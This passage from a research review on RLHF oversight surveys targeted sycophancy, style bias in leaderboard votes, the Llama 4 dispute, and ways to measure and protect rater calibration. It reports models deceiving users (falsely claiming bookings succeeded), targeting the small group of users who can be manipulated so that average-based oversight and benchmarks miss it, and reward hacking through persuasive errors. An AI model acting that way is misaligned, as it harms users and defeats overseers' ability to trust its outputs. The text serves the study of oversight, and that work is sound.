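An overseer who averages over all users could easily miss a problem like this. In the worst case in the first table of the theory section, 72% of the most confident verdicts were wrong after training, compared with 7% before. If training had this effect on 2% of users and no effect on the rest, the overall share of confident verdicts that were wrong would rise only from 7% to 8.3%, assuming both groups gave the same number of confident verdicts per user.

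Standard tests also missed the targeted behavior in the 2% experiment. The trained model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests may therefore catch another general shift like the one in GPT-4o, which was obvious within days, but miss one aimed at a small group of users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the benchmark scores. In the second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking. GPT-4o-mini also scored most of the results, so the study may undercount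 subtle harms.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers concede that the feedback is realistic only for some minorities of users. It measured approval and harmful behaviour, not confidence. Its result about targeting also applies less to paid raters, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and has to learn tactics that work on raters in general.

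### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes trained Wen and colleagues' general reward model, has collected votes on most major models. Visitors compare two models without knowing which ones they are. The site uses the same kind of formula as reward models to turn their votes into scores on a public leaderboard.

In August 2024 the operator, then called LMSYS and later LMArena and Arena, measured how much votes depended on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style terms to the formula:

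$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_k$ is a feature such as the length of its answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a tiny one.

Length had the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, so most of their apparent effect came from appearing in longer answers.

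When one public leaderboard adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th overall and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second public leaderboard that also adjusts for both.

These figures don't show how much of the effect is voter error. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that longer answers may be better, for instance because they include the reasoning. In that case, the adjustment would remove credit the model had earned. Controlled experiments are better evidence on this point. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them recognise correct answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) likewise found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too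 short or had grammatical errors.

The adjustment also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. In 2025, Arena noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and it added emoji and tone to the features it adjusts for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. These figures are observational too, and a language model classified the tone of each answer.

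Votes like these can also influence training. According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models trained on preference data can develop a significant preference for particular formats even when biased examples make up less than 1% of the data.

### The dispute over Llama 4

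Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which wasn't the version that people could download.

In its response of 8 April, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the public version, that version ranked around 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

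Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that the Llama 4 version used for the benchmark was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental".

Meta's tuned and public versions are the nearest thing to a public comparison of a model with and without extra tuning for approval. The tuned version did much better with voters but lost ground when Arena adjusted for tone and style, so part of its advantage was associated with how its answers were written. The announcement doesn't explain how Meta tuned it, and the votes don't measure which version was correct more often. Voters also didn't rate their confidence.

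*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) then made the broader complaint that a few developers could test many variants in secret and publish only the best score. One developer had tested 27. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the benefit was small. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model, and said that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary setting.

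The operator's reply addresses luck. If a developer picks the top scorer from many equally good variants, luck inflates its score, and fresh votes will correct that. But they won't remove an advantage that comes from an appealing style, because new voters like it too. Picking the best of 27 variants by their votes therefore optimizes for approval, even if every published score is accurate. The Decoder quotes the operator's view that if testing helps models to suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people like, but an overseer who uses votes as a sign of correctness needs other evidence that answers with more votes are still more likely to be correct.

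By October 2026, Arena had launched a leaderboard that takes factuality into account. Comparing a model's rank with and without that adjustment could show where approval and factual accuracy differ, but not whether voters had been confident in the false answers.

### An ordinary chatbot and people's own ideas

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* recorded both confidence and correctness in an experiment with a released model, GPT-5.1. The 557 participants had to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. They were users testing their own ideas, not raters judging an AI's output.

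All participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The chatbot then showed another set of three numbers, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. If someone had guessed "goes up by two", the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version might show 2-8-14. A third version showed random even numbers regardless of the guess. The unmodified version ran the game with no instructions about which numbers to choose.

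| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

(A fifth version, told to make people feel intelligent and correct, had a discovery rate of 11.8%.)

About 94% of people who used the unmodified chatbot ended with a wrong rule, yet on average they were surer of their guess than at the start. People who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often and lost most of their confidence. Someone who trusted the group whose confidence had held up would have picked the less accurate one. Within each group, confidence may still have been higher for correct guesses. The researchers didn't test this, so the experiment provides no evidence about metacognitive sensitivity.

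The researchers' explanation doesn't require people to reason badly. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, people think there is an 80% chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and a 20% chance that it is "any even numbers", and they propose rules in those proportions. Say that 10 possible sets fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. When a user proposes the narrow rule, the chatbot picks a set that fits it. If the user thinks the set came from the true rule, they will consider it 100 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and their belief in the narrow rule will rise from 80% to 99.8%. Users who propose the broad rule will usually see a set that rules out the narrow one and become certain that they are right.

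The average belief in the narrow rule across all these people is still 80%, exactly as before. The researchers prove this in general. If $h$ is a possible rule, $d_0$ the first set and $d_1$ a set chosen to fit the user's guess, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

As a group, people have learned nothing about the true rule, but nearly all of them are now almost certain, so their confidence is no longer evidence of who is right.

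The chatbot didn't have to make a false statement for this to happen, since every set it showed could fit the true rule. A rater who checked the sets one by one would have found no errors. The chatbot's choice of sets was misleading, and the user couldn't see how it chose them.

The firmest result is the difference in discovery rate between the unmodified chatbot and random numbers, which was 23.6 points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. But even if all of that 16% had failed to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

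Other comparisons are weaker. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming versions. The researchers call the unmodified and confirming versions equivalent on discovery, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, which is more than either group's discovery rate.

The experiment also can't show that training on approval caused the unmodified chatbot's behaviour, because there was no version of GPT-5.1 from before that training to compare it with. The researchers suggest RLHF as one possible cause, but a chatbot might also offer supporting examples because it treats a stated guess as a request to verify it, or because they are the most natural continuation of the conversation.

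## Testing and protecting the relation during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. An overseer could measure the relation between confidence and accuracy directly by having the same people judge outputs from several checkpoints. Wen and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared only the start and end of training and did not publish confidence ratings for correct outputs.

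### An experiment across checkpoints

1. Researchers choose questions with known answers that raters can't fully check in the time they have. The base policy and, say, four later checkpoints answer each question several times.
2. From each checkpoint, researchers draw equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, using the same questions as far as possible.
3. Every rater judges outputs from all five in random order, without knowing which is which and without seeing any question twice.
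4. For each output, the rater gives a verdict and then the probability that the verdict is right.
5. Raters learn the answers only at the end, and their ratings never enter the training data.

Using equal shares of correct and incorrect outputs keeps changes in the policy's accuracy from affecting the comparison. Researchers can account for the policy's real accuracy afterwards. If raters accept 40% of incorrect outputs and the policy is wrong 20% of the time, accepted errors make up 8% of its outputs. Using the same questions for correct and incorrect outputs leaves out those that a checkpoint always gets wrong. Persuasion may be the only way to win approval on those questions, so they need a separate false positive rate.

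Raters should earn the most by reporting their confidence honestly. One suitable rule pays $1 - (p-y)^2$ dollars, where $p$ is the rater's stated probability that their verdict is right and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Someone who is 75% sure can expect to earn about 81 cents for saying so and 75 cents for claiming certainty. The payments in Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, favoured claims of certainty.

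### Telling the failures apart

Each of the three failures from the cue model would leave a different pattern:

| Failure | False positive rate | Calibration | d' from verdicts | Type 2 AUROC | meta-d'/d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rise in confidence | Rises | Worse | Unchanged | Slightly lower | Unchanged |
| Loss of discrimination | Usually rises | Worse | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
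| Loss of efficiency | Unchanged | Usually worse | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |

The last row shows why to ask for a verdict first, because a single probability can't distinguish a loss of efficiency from a loss of discrimination. Real training could also cause more than one failure at once.

Researchers need to measure both sensitivity and efficiency because the two can rank models differently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' confidence in their own answers, cites a case in which AUROC (sensitivity) and the meta-d' ratio (efficiency) ranked models in exactly opposite orders.

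The ratio fails when discrimination is close to zero, as it was after training in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Subtracting d' from meta-d' avoids dividing by a tiny number, but *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that the difference depends heavily on how well people do the task. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a measure from information theory instead:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

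This is the fraction by which the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether a verdict is right. It can be computed where meta-d' is undefined, but a rater who can't discriminate scores close to zero even with perfect insight, so it can't distinguish the second row of the table from the third. One of Rahnev's measures divides the type 2 AUROC by the value an ideal observer with the same d' and leniency would get. This ratio stays defined when d' is near zero, although there is then little sensitivity to lose.

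### How many judgements it takes

Hanley and McNeil (1982) give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC $A$ based on $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect cases:

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+ n_-}, \quad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

An AUROC of 0.76 measured on 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs has a standard error of 0.024. At an AUROC of 0.66 the standard error is 0.027, so the difference between two such checkpoints has a standard error of 0.036. A fall of 0.10 is 2.8 times that standard error, and a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it about 79% of the time. The same test would detect a fall of 0.05 only about 30% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 770 outputs of each kind.

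Metacognitive sensitivity is harder to measure. For an unbiased rater with perfect insight, the same fall in discrimination lowers the type 2 AUROC from 0.66 to about 0.60. With 400 judgements per checkpoint, researchers would detect this drop only 37% of the time, so they would need about three times as many judgements.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent. If ten raters give 40 judgements each, one gullible rater affects 40 data points. The same problem arises in medical imaging when several lesions come from one patient, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the usual formula may then understate the uncertainty. A common approximation multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the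 400 judgements are equivalent to about 136 independent ones, and the chance of detecting a fall of 0.10 drops from 79% to 36%.

Thirty raters with 40 judgements each would restore the original 79%. For five checkpoints, that is 6,000 judgements, or 300 hours of work at three minutes each. Having the same raters judge every checkpoint should help, because comparing each rater with themselves removes stable differences between raters. It doesn't remove differences in how raters react to the training, which Wen and colleagues found when error rates rose for most raters but not all.

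Forty judgements are also too few to track one person's efficiency. To test how precise the measures are, Rahnev made confidence slightly less informative on 2% of trials. This lowered the average score by 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials and by 1.04 with 400. A small change in one rater would therefore be hard to detect without hundreds of judgements.

### Why a qualification test can pass the wrong raters

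Most rating projects test people before hiring them. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI compared applicants' judgements with those of its researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). This kind of test happens before the policy has adapted to the raters, so it measures how well they judge outputs that weren't optimized for their approval.

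Under the cue model, such a test can't distinguish a rater who checks from one who relies on polish. In the theory section's two cases, one rater relies mostly on checked evidence and the other mostly on surface cues. Both get 69% of verdicts right on natural items. After training gives incorrect outputs the same polish as correct ones, the first rater gets 65% right and the second 54%.

Experiments suggest that selecting raters for accuracy may not prevent confident mistakes. Wen and colleagues screened their raters with a practice round, but those who passed still accepted many more errors from the trained policies. In Koriat's quiz, the higher-scoring students were also more confident in their wrong answers to the misleading questions. Testing applicants' metacognition instead would be unreliable, because Rahnev found that most measures of it give quite different scores when the same person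 is tested again.

Adding wrong answers from a trained policy to the test would remove some of the raters who rely on polish and give the overseer an estimate of the false positive rate on that policy's errors. But the test also needs correct answers from the same policy, or an applicant could pass by rejecting everything that reads well. It also needs more than a handful of items. If the test has ten of the policy's wrong answers and applicants may accept up to three, someone who accepts half of such answers on average still passes 17% of the time.

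Even a better test of raters could go out of date as training changes the policy. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover made subtler errors in later rounds, and a rater who has learned to spot invented quotations may miss a faulty program that passes every simple test. The overseer would have to update the test items with every round of training, which requires knowing which of the newest outputs are wrong. Choosing among applicants also can't help with an error that fools all of them.

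### LACIE: training against a simulated listener

Another approach is to train the model to make raters' confidence more informative. Steyvers and colleagues helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones by selecting answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to produce such wording.

A model called the speaker answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers hid the answer itself and told the listener to pretend it knew nothing about the world, so it had only the tone and supporting details to go on. They then compared answers to the same question in pairs and ranked them by outcome:

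1. Correct and accepted, or incorrect and rejected (equally good)
2. Correct and rejected
3. Incorrect and accepted

The speaker learned from 13,785 such pairs through direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. An incorrect answer that is accepted counts as the worst outcome here, whereas ordinary approval training rewards it.

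For the smallest speaker, Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 after training on correctness alone. The trained speaker hedged more when it was likely to be wrong and sounded more confident when it was right. Its confident answers were sometimes rude. It gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale when it answered, with 100% confidence, that Pearl Harbor was attacked in December.

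The researchers then showed raters the answers Mistral-7B gave to 100 questions before and after training, leaving out cases where the rater already knew the answer.

| Model | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, accepted | Incorrect, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| After LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

(The last column is the totals, 79 and 78, minus the other three columns.) The false positive rate fell from 76% to 41%, while acceptance of correct answers barely changed. These counts imply that d' rose from about 0.3 to 1.1, so raters got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones rather than just becoming stricter.

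This is the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found, but the evidence is much weaker. Only five people took part, and to qualify they had to judge four obvious examples correctly, two written in a confident tone and two in an unconfident one, so the test may have favoured people who judge by tone. Some of the rejected outputs were probably not answers at all. On a larger set of questions, the trained speaker gave no answer 25% of the time, up from 0.8%, and rejecting "I don't know" takes little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Declining to answer is still useful to an overseer, especially as the original model had answered correctly only 33% of the questions that the trained one declined, compared with 62% of the rest.

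Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked raters how confident they were in each decision but did not report the results, so the effect on metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency is unknown.

During LACIE training, a policy can't gain by making the simulated listener accept an answer that the researchers know is wrong. It could still defeat this protection by finding wording that the listener takes as doubtful but people find convincing. The human test suggests that this didn't happen, but the training lasted at most 250 steps, and nobody has tested much stronger optimization against the listener.

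A more likely problem arises if the developer later trains the same model on rater approval. LACIE makes tone a better guide to correctness, so raters have good reason to trust the model's tone. Approval training would again reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct, and raters who have learned to trust tone could be easier to mislead than before. The study didn't include this later training.

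The ranking also depends on knowing the correct answers, so LACIE can help with work that nobody can check only if what the model learns from checkable questions carries over. In one test of this, the researchers trained a model on trivia and then tested it on questions about common misconceptions. Truthfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone. But a model scored the responses, and these questions also had known answers.

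### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer could go further and reward the policy for making raters' confidence accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this for a model's own stated confidence, with a reward that adds a penalty for miscalibration to a score for correctness. With the rater's output confidence $c$ in its place, the reward would be

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Raising the rater's confidence from 50% to 90% increases the reward for a correct output from 0.75 to 0.99, but lowers it for an incorrect output from −0.25 to −0.81. No incorrect output can score above 0, and no correct one below it, so the policy can't profit from being obviously wrong.

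No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a policy on human raters' own calibrated confidence. The nearest methods calibrate something else:

- *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), like *Beyond Binary Rewards*, calibrates the confidence that a model states in its own answers.
- *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. If a persuasive error would win over 90% of people, a well-calibrated automatic rater should favour it with 90% confidence.
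- *PEBS* (2026) corrects a reward model for differences in how individual raters use the rating scale. It does not test whether their ratings track correctness.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a model to write text from which readers can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. During training, a small network stands in for the reader. It extracts possible answers from the text and assigns each a probability, and the model gets a higher reward when those probabilities fit the truth. The evaluation also used human forecasts. The method includes a KL penalty because the model could otherwise over-optimize against the network, for example by finding phrases to which the network assigns 70% but which people take to mean "certain".

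All these rewards for correctness need an answer key. A developer could use such a reward for the minority of questions with known answers and ordinary approval for the rest, but the policy might learn to tell the two kinds of question apart. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to pick out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice. No one has tested whether a policy would likewise learn to be well calibrated only on questions with known answers.

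*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes correcting rater feedback without an answer key, by modelling what raters believe about the AI's behaviour. An overseer with such a model can work out which mistakes the feedback contains. The belief model need not be exact, as long as it is broad enough to include the raters' actual beliefs. The paper is theoretical, and a policy could still exploit any belief that the model leaves out.

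### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the definition of a correlated proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation $r$ with the proxy. The method finds the one under which the current policy would do worst, trains the policy to do better on it, and repeats. For outputs that the base policy can produce, the worst case has an exact solution:

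$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

The symbols and units are the same as in the earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, so the new one doesn't prove any more policies safe, but it puts a tighter limit on how far accuracy could fall under the rest. In the first worked example, confidence and correctness had a correlation of 0.45 and half the outputs were correct. If training raises average confidence by one standard deviation at a $\chi^2$ of 2, the old bound allows accuracy to fall by 29 points, and the new one by 22.

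The method would in principle solve the problem of rare persuasive errors. In the theory section's example, half the outputs were correct and scored 1, and one in 200 was a persuasive error that scored 3. For a policy that produced only persuasive errors, the new bound on accuracy is zero, one standard deviation below the original 50%, which matches the policy's true accuracy. For a policy that produced only correct outputs, the bound guarantees at least 84% accuracy. Training on the bound would therefore favour the correct outputs, although the persuasive errors score three times as high.

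This works only if the overseer knows the correlation, which is 0.92 in the example. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample with known true rewards. But a random sample could easily miss the rare persuasive errors. In a sample without them, the score matches correctness perfectly, so the estimated correlation is 1, the penalty disappears, and the method trains the policy towards persuasive errors just as ordinary optimization would.

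Even in a simple simulation, a wrong setting of $r$ can make the policy far worse than the base policy. In a tomato-watering task where the base policy's true reward was 5.96, the method scored 8.24 when the researchers set $r$ to 0.4, but only 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.37 at 0.9. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value when the true reward is unknown, and recommend starting with a moderate one.

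Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, one of them RLHF. No human raters took part. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a larger one supplied the "true" reward, as in the earlier test by Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Method | "True" reward in the RLHF test |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 15.97 |
| Several reward models combined | 16.12 |
| Worst-case training | 16.32 |
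| Laidlaw and colleagues' $\chi^2$ penalty | 16.51 |

The new method beat the base policy but not the older penalty. It did better on the worst-case reward, but it was trained to improve that. An overseer who cares about one particular true reward, such as correctness, has no evidence from this test that the new method is better than the older penalty.

A policy could also get around the method by finding new outputs that it doesn't detect as new. The correlation doesn't constrain outputs that the base policy never produces, so the method has to keep the policy away from them. To do this, it relies on a separate network to estimate how unusual each output is. In two of the five environments, this network flagged no unfamiliar behaviour from any of the trained policies. The researchers say it may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events.
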